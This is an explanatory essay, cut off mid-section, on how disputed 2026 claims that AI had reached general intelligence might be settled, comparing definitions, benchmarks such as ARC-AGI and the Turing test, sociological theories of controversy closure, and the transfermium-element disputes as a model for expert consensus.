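# How disputed claims of artificial general intelligence would be settled: by definition, by expert consensus or by consequences

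## What is in dispute, and what it means to settle it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with the breadth of human intellectual ability, though people dispute its exact meaning. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said he personally believed his company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Others denied that it had, and the two sides shared no test for AGI. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI Institute at the University of New South Wales, doubted that a single test will ever exist.

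How a dispute over an AGI claim could end depends on what the parties disagree about. They disagree about several things at once, partly because the term's meaning has changed more than once.

### Where the term came from

The goal of artificial general intelligence is older than the phrase, which caught on only in the late 1990s and early 2000s. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told the magazine that the phrase appealed to researchers who saw their field narrowing to single tasks. Their standard example of this narrowing was Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess.

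These researchers were outsiders. Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of AGI research, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that in the 1990s people took anyone who talked about building thinking machines for a "nutcase". Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time and now teaches ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Germany, remembers the term "AGI" as a pejorative because it divided her colleagues into those who pursued the real goal and those who supposedly wasted their time on narrow ones. Some of the narrow work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped the whole field.

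Companies took over the term "artificial general intelligence" in the 2010s. According to the AI Now Institute, OpenAI and others initially used it to mean a machine intelligence that would rival and then surpass people's, and later made it central to their marketing.

The meaning of AGI then shifted in two ways. Robots continued to struggle to handle objects, and Mitchell notes that common definitions of AGI then lost their connection with the physical world. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an Internet connection. This made AGI easier to reach, since a machine no longer had to grease a car, as Minsky's would. Meanwhile, many people began to use "AGI" for something well above the human level, which made it harder to reach. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, objects that generality and level are separate dimensions,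 since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Because of these shifts, two people who learned the term ten years apart may well mean different things by it.

### Three definitions that pull apart

People in the current dispute most often quote the definition in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* identifies two requirements in this wording. A system must be capable across many kinds of work and do that work without a person directing every step. Each requirement is a criterion, a stated condition that a thing must meet to belong to a class. The word "most" supplies a threshold, the level at which a criterion counts as met. This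 threshold is loose because "most" could refer to most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid, which would give different answers for the same system.

Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, wages and regulation. If so, a system could meet a definition of AGI based on economic value, or stop meeting it, because wages changed, even if the system itself did not.

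Small changes in wording also matter. When Fortune (2026) paraphrased OpenAI's definition at the launch of Astra, it changed "most" work to "all" work, and outperforming humans to performing as well as or better than they do. The first change raises the threshold a great deal, and the second lowers it a little. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, which led Johnson to ask which humans, at what, and with which tools.

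A cognitive definition of AGI leaves wages out. In its strict form, AGI is a system that can do any intellectual task a human can do. Walsh seems to have this form in mind when he doubts that Astra matches all human cognitive capabilities and says he is confident that people will find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Goldstuck, in *AI is now superior to humans*, uses a milder form, in which AGI performs most intellectual tasks at or above the human level. One task of the kind Walsh describes would refute a claim of AGI under the strict definition but would prove very little against a claim under the milder one.

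Other researchers define general intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and care less about what a system can already do. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark as an attempt to measure this ability. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. ARC-AGI-3 places a system in an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions, and the system has to work out both the rules and the goal. Human testers solve essentially all of these environments. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, finds current models inadequate by a similar standard. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would read far less than a person and learn much better.

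A system could meet one of the three definitions and fail another. A model trained on an enormous record of office work might outperform people at most paid jobs but do badly at anything outside that record. It could satisfy the charter and fail the learning definition. A system that learns superbly but has not yet been trained for any job would do the reverse. A model without a body might manage every intellectual task a human can do, but whether it satisfied the charter would depend on how much of the economy's work is manual.

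All three are definitions by conditions: they state what a member of the class must be like. A definition by list names the members instead. People have defined planets both ways, which is how Pluto could stand on a familiar list and fail a later set of conditions. A list gives an instant answer for every system on it and no answer for the system that appears next month. Conditions reach new cases, but somebody has to interpret them and measure against them. Brockman leaned towards the list when he told reporters, in Fortune's account, that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI. That puts a name on the list and leaves open what earned it the place. (A list of tasks that a system must pass is still a definition by conditions, because it describes what members can do and does not say which systems they are.)

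### What a system can do, what the word means, and who decides

Someone who rejects the claim that AGI has arrived may be disputing what a system can do, what "AGI" means, or whether the speaker has the authority to declare its arrival.

Business Standard reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard test and 99.9% in a custom setup. The model was the same both times, but the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test, was different. The standard harness discarded Astra's reasoning after every move, while the custom one let Astra keep it. What Astra can do with and without this memory is a question of fact, and the two runs answer it for these puzzles. How well Astra copes with the messier world outside them is also a question of fact, and more testing would help answer it. But whether the 62.7% or the 99.9% should count towards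 AGI is a question about criteria, which no further run of the test can answer.

Other disputes are about the word "AGI" itself. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts his claim with recent research papers that denied it. R&D World reports that Huang meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that AGI exists, because the sceptic uses "AGI" to mean something more.

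A dispute is verbal when it exists only because the parties use a word differently. One way to detect this is to have them state their disagreement without the word. If two sides stop saying "AGI" and still expect different things of the same system, they disagree about facts, but if they expect the same things, their dispute was verbal.

Agüera y Arcas argues that AGI came with language, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Bach replies, in effect, that a system that needs the entire Internet for training and vast computing power for simple queries is not yet general. Their observations are compatible once the term "AGI" is set aside. The two men would still disagree about which feature of intelligence matters most, and that disagreement is neither about a fact about Astra nor merely about how a word is used. People also have good reason to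 fight over a word's meaning when money, contracts or laws depend on it.

Many real arguments mix questions of fact with questions of meaning. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus objects that people who announce AGI confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility, which he regards as historically central to the idea. His objection raises both the factual question of how flexible the models are and the question of whether a system must be flexible in that way to count as AGI. A defender of the announcements could disagree with him on either.

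The remaining disagreement is about who has the authority to declare AGI. On 6 September 2026 Huang posted the words "AGI has arrived". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, who called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". His objection would stand even if Huang were right, because it is about who gets to decide. Brockman left readers to judge for themselves whether Astra qualified, as The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports.

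### How a controversy ends

Historians, philosophers and sociologists who study scientific controversies call the end of one its closure. The term is useful because it does not imply that anybody found the right answer. In *Ethical theory and the problem of closure*, a chapter in Engelhardt and Caplan's edited volume *Scientific controversies*, Beauchamp (1987) insists that closure is the termination of a controversy, not the process that led to it. He warns that the everyday word blurs an important difference between controversies that end in a final resolution and those that end short of resolution or short of the truth.

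A dispute over AGI could end in several ways. Someone might produce an argument that withstands every objection. Nearly everyone might come to agree, for good reasons or bad. An authoritative body might issue a ruling, the parties might compromise, or people might lose interest. Only the sound argument gives any assurance that the answer is correct, and if the dispute is about what a word means, there may be no correct answer.

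Beauchamp examines five senses of "closure" and works with the last, which he stipulates. He does not claim that it captures ordinary English or uncovers a deeper meaning. He admits that such a stipulation is not profound philosophy, but says it can reduce misunderstanding. People who argue about AGI can likewise state what they will mean by the term, as long as nobody mistakes the stipulation for a discovery.

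In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, the sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984) described two mechanisms that end controversies. They called the first rhetorical closure. In science, this happens when a "crucial" experiment or "knockdown" argument ends the debate for the wider community, although it does not convince the specialists closest to the question.

Pinch and Bijker's main scientific example concerns the shape of the Sun. In 1967 the Princeton physicist Robert Dicke reported that the Sun was wider across its equator than from pole to pole. If he was right, a rival theory of gravity might explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit that physicists credited Einstein's general relativity with explaining. By 1974 eighteen major theoretical papers had challenged him. Then a new measurement by Henry Hill contradicted Dicke's and effectively ended the controversy. Physicists cited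 Hill whenever the issue seemed likely to return, and nobody explored the possible loopholes in his experiment. The case shows that physicists dropped the dispute before examining the evidence that ended it. It does not show that they reached the wrong answer, because Pinch and Bijker deliberately stay neutral on who was right.

In technology, advertising can also declare a problem solved without solving it. Riders of nineteenth-century high-wheeled bicycles risked bad falls, and advertising for a lower machine, the "Facile", promised them "almost absolute safety". Engineers of the time knew that the machine's height and the rider's forward position still caused problems.

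A benchmark score could close an argument over AGI in this way if it impressed the public more than the people who understood the test. Brockman announced that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated", meaning that a model had come close to the maximum score. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

Pinch and Bijker call their other mechanism closure by redefinition of the problem, and their example is the bicycle's air tyre. Dunlop and the tyre's other backers offered it as a cure for vibration, which sporting cyclists on high-wheelers did not consider a problem. Most engineers considered the tyre a monstrosity, and the public found it ugly and funny. The crowd laughed when it first appeared on a racing track, but stopped when it outpaced all its rivals. Handicappers soon had to give riders on high-wheelers a considerable start against air-tyred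 machines, and before long no serious racer used any other tyre.

The cyclists and the public came to accept the tyre as a way to go as fast as possible, though nobody had persuaded them that vibration mattered. The engineers accepted it separately, so different groups reached closure in different ways. Pinch and Bijker add that this outcome was not logically necessary. A critic could have replied that speed is not the most important quality of a bicycle, or that a race track is a poor model of an ordinary road.

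Something similar happened in the history of the term AGI. When greasing cars and handling objects proved hard, definitions of AGI stopped including those tasks, though they remained hard. People could likewise drop the question of whether AI systems match the human mind if they come to judge the systems by the work they get done. Goldstuck already accepts that ordinary users may experience Astra as AGI, but denies that this would make it AGI. Those users might consider the question settled while researchers go on arguing.

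It is uncertain how far the bicycle case applies to AGI. Pinch and Bijker examined only two closure mechanisms, said that others needed study, and found no close parallel to the air tyre in their solar case. They speculated that redefinition works better in technology than in science because more groups have a say. AGI involves at least researchers, companies, investors, lawmakers and users. If the speculation is right, redefinition is a likely route to closure, and the dispute could close without an answer to the question people are asking now.

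### Four views

Views on how claims of AGI will be settled tend to fall into four groups. Some people expect agreement on conditions and thresholds that anyone can then check a system against. Others would leave the verdict to experts, whose broad agreement might show in a survey, a vote, a panel's finding or their writing. A third group expects the systems' effects on work, science and the economy to determine whether they count as AGI. And some hold that nobody needs a verdict, because people can describe what AI systems do, and decide how to respond, without first agreeing on what to call them.

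## The case for agreed criteria

Supporters of agreed criteria want people to decide what will count as AGI, and how to test for it, before any system is tested. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a threshold in his statement, so a sceptic had no stated condition to check Astra against.

At its best, a fixed test gives a public result that anyone with access to the system can reproduce. The result should be the same whether the tester sells AI systems or has spent years criticising them. It matters when the standard is chosen, because people who already know a result can pick the standard that gives them the answer they want. Before the result, they don't know which standard will favour them, so opponents can sometimes agree on one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) has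 more than thirty authors, including both Marcus and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

Writing the criteria is the hard part. Researchers have proposed a mathematical formula, a grid of levels, a battery of human ability tests and a measure of how fast a system learns.

### A formula for intelligence

Shane Legg, who coined the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2001 without knowing that another author had used it in 1997, wanted a definition that did not depend on human beings at all. He and Marcus Hutter started from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns this into a number:

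Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, which can be a program, a person or anything else that receives information and chooses actions.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program could describe, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1.
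- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity. This favours agents that prefer the simplest explanation of what they have seen. The same preference earns marks on IQ test questions about the next number in a sequence.

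The formula sensibly gives Deep Blue a low score. The chess computer gets a very high reward in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight because chess is complex, and Deep Blue gets little reward anywhere else. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions produced reward would score higher, because it gets some reward in many simple environments.

However, nobody can calculate the score. Finding K(μ) requires finding the shortest program that produces a given description. Trying every shorter program does not work, because some run forever and no general method can identify all of those. K can therefore only be approximated, and the sum has infinitely many terms. For these reasons, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) treats the measure as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

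The formula also leaves open the choice of programming language, or formally of "reference machine", which affects K, the length of the shortest program. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the machine alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable machines. But K is in an exponent, so a difference of ten bits changes an environment's weight about a thousandfold. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a suitable choice of machine can bring any agent's score as close as one likes to its score in a single environment. A machine chosen to favour chess could therefore give Deep Blue a very high score. The formula also has no threshold for AGI. It has a theoretical maximum, but nobody knows how far below it a human would score.

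### Levels and profiles

Legg later worked on two proposals at Google DeepMind that measure AI systems against people. One, *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), sorts systems on a grid by performance and generality. This separates the two dimensions that Agüera y Arcas complains people confuse.

The performance levels run from 0 (no AI) to 5. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's summary (*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, 2025), level 2 ("Competent") requires performance at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, level 3 ("Expert") the 90th and level 4 ("Virtuoso") the 99th. A level 5 system ("Superhuman") outperforms everyone. Each system is also classed as either narrow or general, and a general system must reach the stated level on most tasks. The copy of the grid in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024)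 lists Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as Virtuoso but narrow, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as Superhuman but narrow. General systems of about 2024 reached only level 1, "Emerging AGI".

This grid lets people argue about a system's level instead of whether it is AGI. That is an improvement, but the grid has only two values for generality, so a system that handles a third of all intellectual tasks has no obvious place on it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the two-value scale and proposed five degrees of generality.

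Placing a system on the grid also requires tests. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, again including Legg and Morris, proposed a way to build them in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

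The procedure has three stages. First, a system attempts a range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers cannot train on them, and an outside party should audit the tasks and the results. Second, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education attempts the same tasks under the same conditions. Third, the evaluators work out what percentage of these people the system beats on each faculty.

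This produces a profile of ten percentages, with no overall score. Burnell and colleagues do not say which profile would amount to AGI. They expect a system above the human median in all ten faculties to do well in many real situations. They would want further scrutiny before drawing any conclusions even about a system at the 99th percentile in all ten, because no practical sample captures everything people can do.

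Most people would not beat the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would do so. The true share would be larger because human abilities tend to go together, but it would still be a minority. This makes the criterion an odd definition of human-level intelligence, although it may be a sensible one for a machine that is supposed to stand in for many different people.

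Much of this framework is still a plan. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google therefore launched a public competition to build the missing tests, announced in Burnell and Kelly's *Measuring progress toward AGI* (2026). The team also decided to test whole systems with their built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together. They acknowledge that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

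### Ten domains and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They score systems on ten domains of ability, each worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed over a century by studying which test results rise and fall together.

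| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

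GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4 on the tests in "A Definition of AGI", but none of the gain came from storing new memories. The memory tasks are ordinary ones, such as recalling a grocery list or summarising the ending of a draft novel that the user shared the day before. In October 2025, the paper described a score of 100 as unlikely within a year.

The criteria specify tasks and give examples, but include no fixed set of questions. This makes the definition harder to defeat by training on the test, and anyone can grade a system by hand. Two graders can also reach different totals, which the authors accept. The verdict therefore still depends to some extent on who is judging, which agreed criteria were supposed to prevent.

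*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, credits this approach with taking its domains from a theory that no AI company can revise. But somebody still has to adapt the human tests to machines, decide what a system may remember between questions, weight the domains and combine the results. The audit found that these choices can affect the verdict. Hendrycks and colleagues regard their equal weights as one reasonable option among several.

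### When the scoring rule decides

An invented example shows how much the method of combining scores can matter. Suppose everyone agrees on ten domains, how to test them, and that an overall result of 80 is enough for AGI. A score of 100 is the level of a well-educated adult. System A scores 100 in knowledge, writing and mathematics, 95 in reasoning and speed, 90 in working memory and memory retrieval, and 85 in vision and hearing, but 10 in storing new memories. System B scores 75 in all ten domains.

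| Scoring rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 85 | 75 |
| Weakest domain | 10 | 75 |
| Share of domains at 80 or above | 90% | 0% |
| Share of domains at 90 or above | 70% | 0% |

Parties who agree on every measurement can still disagree about whether a system is AGI, because the answer depends on how the scores are combined. A qualifies under a simple average of the scores, but B does not. Neither qualifies if systems are judged by their weakest domain, though B comes far closer than A. If the rule is the share of domains passed, A qualifies when the pass mark for a domain is 80 but not when it is 90.

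More testing would not settle a disagreement about whether a system's strengths can make up for its weaknesses. In practice they often can. Developers give models very long working memories to make up for poor long-term storage, and search tools to make up for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality. A long working memory is expensive and, they say, fails on tasks that require weeks of accumulated context. Someone who cares only whether the work gets done might answer that these workarounds are as legitimate as a person keeping a diary.

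Hendrycks and his co-authors compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, yet they add the domain scores together. They warn that a system with a total of 90 but nothing for memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. Their threshold of 100 avoids this problem because it requires full marks in every domain, but it is very high. They describe it as the level of a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, which presumably excludes many well-educated adults. Anyone who wants a lower threshold has to choose and defend a rule for combining the domain scores.

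### Measuring how fast a system learns

François Chollet, a former Google engineer, argued in 2019 that a benchmark score measures skill, which developers can increase with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI tests are designed to isolate this ability, as the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains.

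ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, shows the test-taker a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle is different, so memorising old ones should not help. The puzzles require only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical. People take about 30 seconds on each puzzle. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the grids but requires several steps of reasoning, and people take about five minutes per puzzle.

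ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with the unexplained games that Live Science describes. Most of the games are private, and the designers made these different in kind from the public ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them solved completely on first sight.

The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with a fairly good human player. If the person needs 10 actions to finish a level and the system needs 20, the system gets (10/20)², or 25%, for that level. If it needs 100 actions, it gets 1%. Squaring the ratio penalises systems that try everything until something works. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last a third.

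None of the three tests remained difficult for AI models. The winner of the first ARC-AGI-1 competition, in 2020, scored about 20%, and ARC Prize's *Results* now lists several models at 98.5%. The foundation suspects that training on ARC data explains part of this progress. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the numbers that ARC files assign to colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. The best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test launched in early 2026. By November, GPT-6.2 had scored 100%, and models from Google and Anthropic had scored 99% and 98%.

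The foundation regards the gap between AI and human-level intelligence as "definitionally a moving target" and builds a new test when models catch up. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life, but the foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve them. The test can therefore count against a claim of AGI but cannot establish one.

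Even a carefully designed test needed new decisions after the results arrived. In the spring, the foundation planned to keep special harnesses out of its official results. One reason was that a harness from researchers at Duke had raised Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. In September, after Astra did much better with its provider's method of preserving its reasoning, the foundation decided to report both kinds of result. This is defensible, since people also remember their recent thoughts, but a fixed test was supposed to make such decisions unnecessary.

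Some researchers doubt that the tests measure anything general. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called the first version of ARC "so specific and weird" in the Science News article *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. In the same article, José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València suggested that the test might only assess how well a model recognises images.

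### The test that a machine passed

The Turing test is the closest the field has come to an agreed criterion. Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, decades before any machine could pass. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, and both try to seem human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell which is which.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the test in this original form. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online participants and registered their hypotheses in advance. In each game, an interrogator chatted with both witnesses at once for up to five minutes and then chose the one they believed was human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

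The results depended heavily on the models' instructions. When a prompt told GPT-4.5 to act like an introverted young person who used slang, interrogators took it for the human in 73% of its games, so they picked it more often than the real person. Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same prompt, won 56% of its games, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. Without the persona, the two models won 36% and 38%.

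Jones and Bergen also had to rule out the possibility that the interrogators were simply careless. They included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which won only 23% of its games. The interrogators could evidently spot a weak machine. (GPT-4o, without a persona, did no better than ELIZA, at 21%.)

A machine passed a famous test whose basic form was 75 years old, and people went on arguing about AGI as before. One reason is that the test, as Jones and Bergen conclude, measures humanlikeness and only indirectly intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they took a witness's ignorance as a sign of humanity, they were usually right. The successful prompt accordingly told the model not to show wide knowledge of the world, so passing the test did not show the breadth of its intellect.

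There was also never general agreement that a machine which passed the test would be intelligent, although the test was well known. Turing suggested a length of five minutes, but did not say who the interrogators should be, how much they should know or whether they should be paid for being right. A sceptic can still ask for a longer test with expert judges, and Jones and Bergen suggest both for future work. Philosophers have objected since at least the 1960s that human judges are too easy to fool. Others have argued that the test is too hard, because the machine has to deceive while the person only has to be honest.

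### Moving goalposts and lowering them

Each time sceptics propose a new test for AGI, they can be accused of moving the goalposts. Hendrycks and colleagues make this accusation in their opening lines, complaining that the criteria for AGI shift whenever AI masters something that people once thought required human intellect, such as mathematics or art. The accusation has merit, because if a sceptic names a new test every time a system passes the last one, no result could ever prove the sceptic wrong.

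The usual reply is that a test can turn out to be a bad one after a machine passes it. People choose a test because they believe that only an intelligent system could pass it, and a machine that passes by other means shows that they were wrong. The standard example is Deep Blue's win over Kasparov, which showed that playing chess well does not require general intelligence. Legg and Hutter point out that a change to the rules would have left the computer useless without human help, while Kasparov would still have been a formidable player.

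The date of a criticism can sometimes show which side is right. The complaint about gullible judges is some sixty years old, so a critic who repeats it today has not changed the criteria. The ARC Prize Foundation likewise gave its warning about ARC-AGI-3 before any model could play the games well. A critic who finds a test's faults only when a machine passes it has a weaker case, although the faults may be real. The case is stronger if the critic can name the shortcut the machine took, as the foundation did with the colour code.

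One way to claim AGI is to lower the bar for it. In *The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence*, Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, notes that someone could define a robot as self-aware if it recognises itself in a mirror. Such a robot is not very hard to build, and when somebody built one, news reports said it was self-aware. Readers who had never heard of the narrow definition understood the word in its ordinary sense. Ng sees the same temptation to lower the bar for AGI, although a careful definition could give the field a clear milestone if it were widely accepted.

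Forrester's analysts announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, a defensible claim under their own definition. An earlier Forrester forecast had described a first stage, "competent AGI", in which a system works effectively within a specific domain, under close supervision, on tasks that take days. Such a system can identify gaps in its own knowledge but cannot reliably fill them. Forrester wrote this definition down in advance, as the case for agreed criteria demands. But a system that works in one domain is hardly general, and OpenAI's charter requires high autonomy where Forrester allows close supervision. *Levels of AGI* sets a much higher standard for "Competent AGI", which it defines as performance at the median of skilled adults across most tasks. Writing a definition down early prevents its author from adjusting it later, but doesn't give anyone else a reason to accept it.

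### Whether there is a natural place for the line

A threshold would be easier to agree on if AI systems fell into two groups with a clear gap between them, as planets and smaller bodies arguably do, because any line through the gap would sort the systems in the same way. The thresholds proposed so far are round numbers (the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles, or a score of 100). They look like conventions rather than observed boundaries between groups of systems.

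It would also help if all abilities rose together, because the choice of scoring rule would then matter much less. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested whether they do, using 39 language models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks. Wherever he had enough data to compare two benchmarks, models that did better on one tended to do better on the other. The correlations averaged 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, he then calculated the single combined score that best captures the differences between models. It accounted for 90% of the variation. In people, the figure is usually between 40% and 60%. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites, found 66% across 591 models.

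The 90% figure may understate how much the weights matter, because a sample that mixes weak early models with strong recent ones will show strong correlations even between skills that have little to do with each other. Developers also train their models on overlapping data and aim at the same benchmarks, which can raise the correlations further. Krakauer therefore looked at shorter periods separately, using four benchmarks. The combined score accounted for 92% of the variation from early 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% after September 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. These models seemed to do better on problems that need a long search for the answer, while others did better at broad recall. The last period contains only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm the split. If the split is real, abilities were becoming less correlated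 just as claims of AGI were growing, and the choice of scoring rule began to matter more.

His data show no obvious gap either. On a scale where the weakest model in the sample gets 0 and the strongest 100, GPT-3.5 scores 14, GPT-4 58 and GPT-4o 86. The scale includes no human score, so it could not show where the human level lies even if the models did fall into two groups.

The ARC-AGI-3 results are the best candidate for a natural gap. ARC Prize lists 19 scores dated between July and November 2026. Six are above 96%, ten are below 11%, and only three fall in between. The foundation noticed something similar within the games, where a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands how a game works. The gap could be a real divide between systems that can work out an unfamiliar situation and those that cannot.

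The scoring formula exaggerates the divide, however, because a system that needs three times as many actions as a person gets only 11%. The harness may also differ between entries. The gap disappears on ARC-AGI-2, where the same 19 entries range from 52.6% to 95.8%, with no two neighbouring scores more than six points apart. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and were only about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2, but on ARC-AGI-3 Sonnet scored 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. A threshold of 50% on ARC-AGI-3 would clearly separate the two models, but somebody would still have to judge whether passing it shows general intelligence or only skill at one kind of game.

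## The case for expert consensus

Supporters of expert consensus believe that no test can replace expert judgement. General intelligence takes too many forms for a short list of tasks to capture, and a system can pass any one test by a shortcut that the test's designers did not foresee. Somebody therefore has to weigh all the evidence together, including the system's failures and whatever engineers know about how it works. Supporters would give this job to people with the right training and consider the question settled when nearly all of them agree.

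Four scholars argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that AGI already exists. They wrote that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* People can still recognise clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. For cases in between, the scholars wrote, "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates."

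Scientists already settle some questions like this. The best precedent is the way chemists and physicists decide whether somebody has made a new element.

### The transfermium wars

Physicists make the heaviest elements by firing lighter nuclei at heavy ones. Most of the products split at once, only a handful of atoms may survive, and unwanted reactions can give similar signals. Between 1955 and 1984, laboratories published contradictory claims to elements 101 to 109. Most came from Berkeley in California and Dubna in the Soviet Union, and a West German laboratory in Darmstadt began competing with them after 1976. People sometimes call the quarrel the "transfermium wars" because these elements follow fermium, element 100, as Chemistry World's *Why the rules are changing in the search for superheavies* recounts.

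The first attempt to end the dispute failed. In 1974 the international unions of chemistry (IUPAC) and physics (IUPAP) appointed three Americans, three Soviet scientists and three people from other countries to consider the claims to elements 104 and 105. The group never met or issued a report. Greenwood (1997), in *Recent developments concerning the discovery of elements 101-111*, blames this partly on the group's composition.

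Greenwood was a member of the group that succeeded. In 1987 the two unions chose nine senior scientists for it, none from the United States, the Soviet Union or West Germany. They split the work so that the group would write criteria for recognising a discovery before judging the claims.

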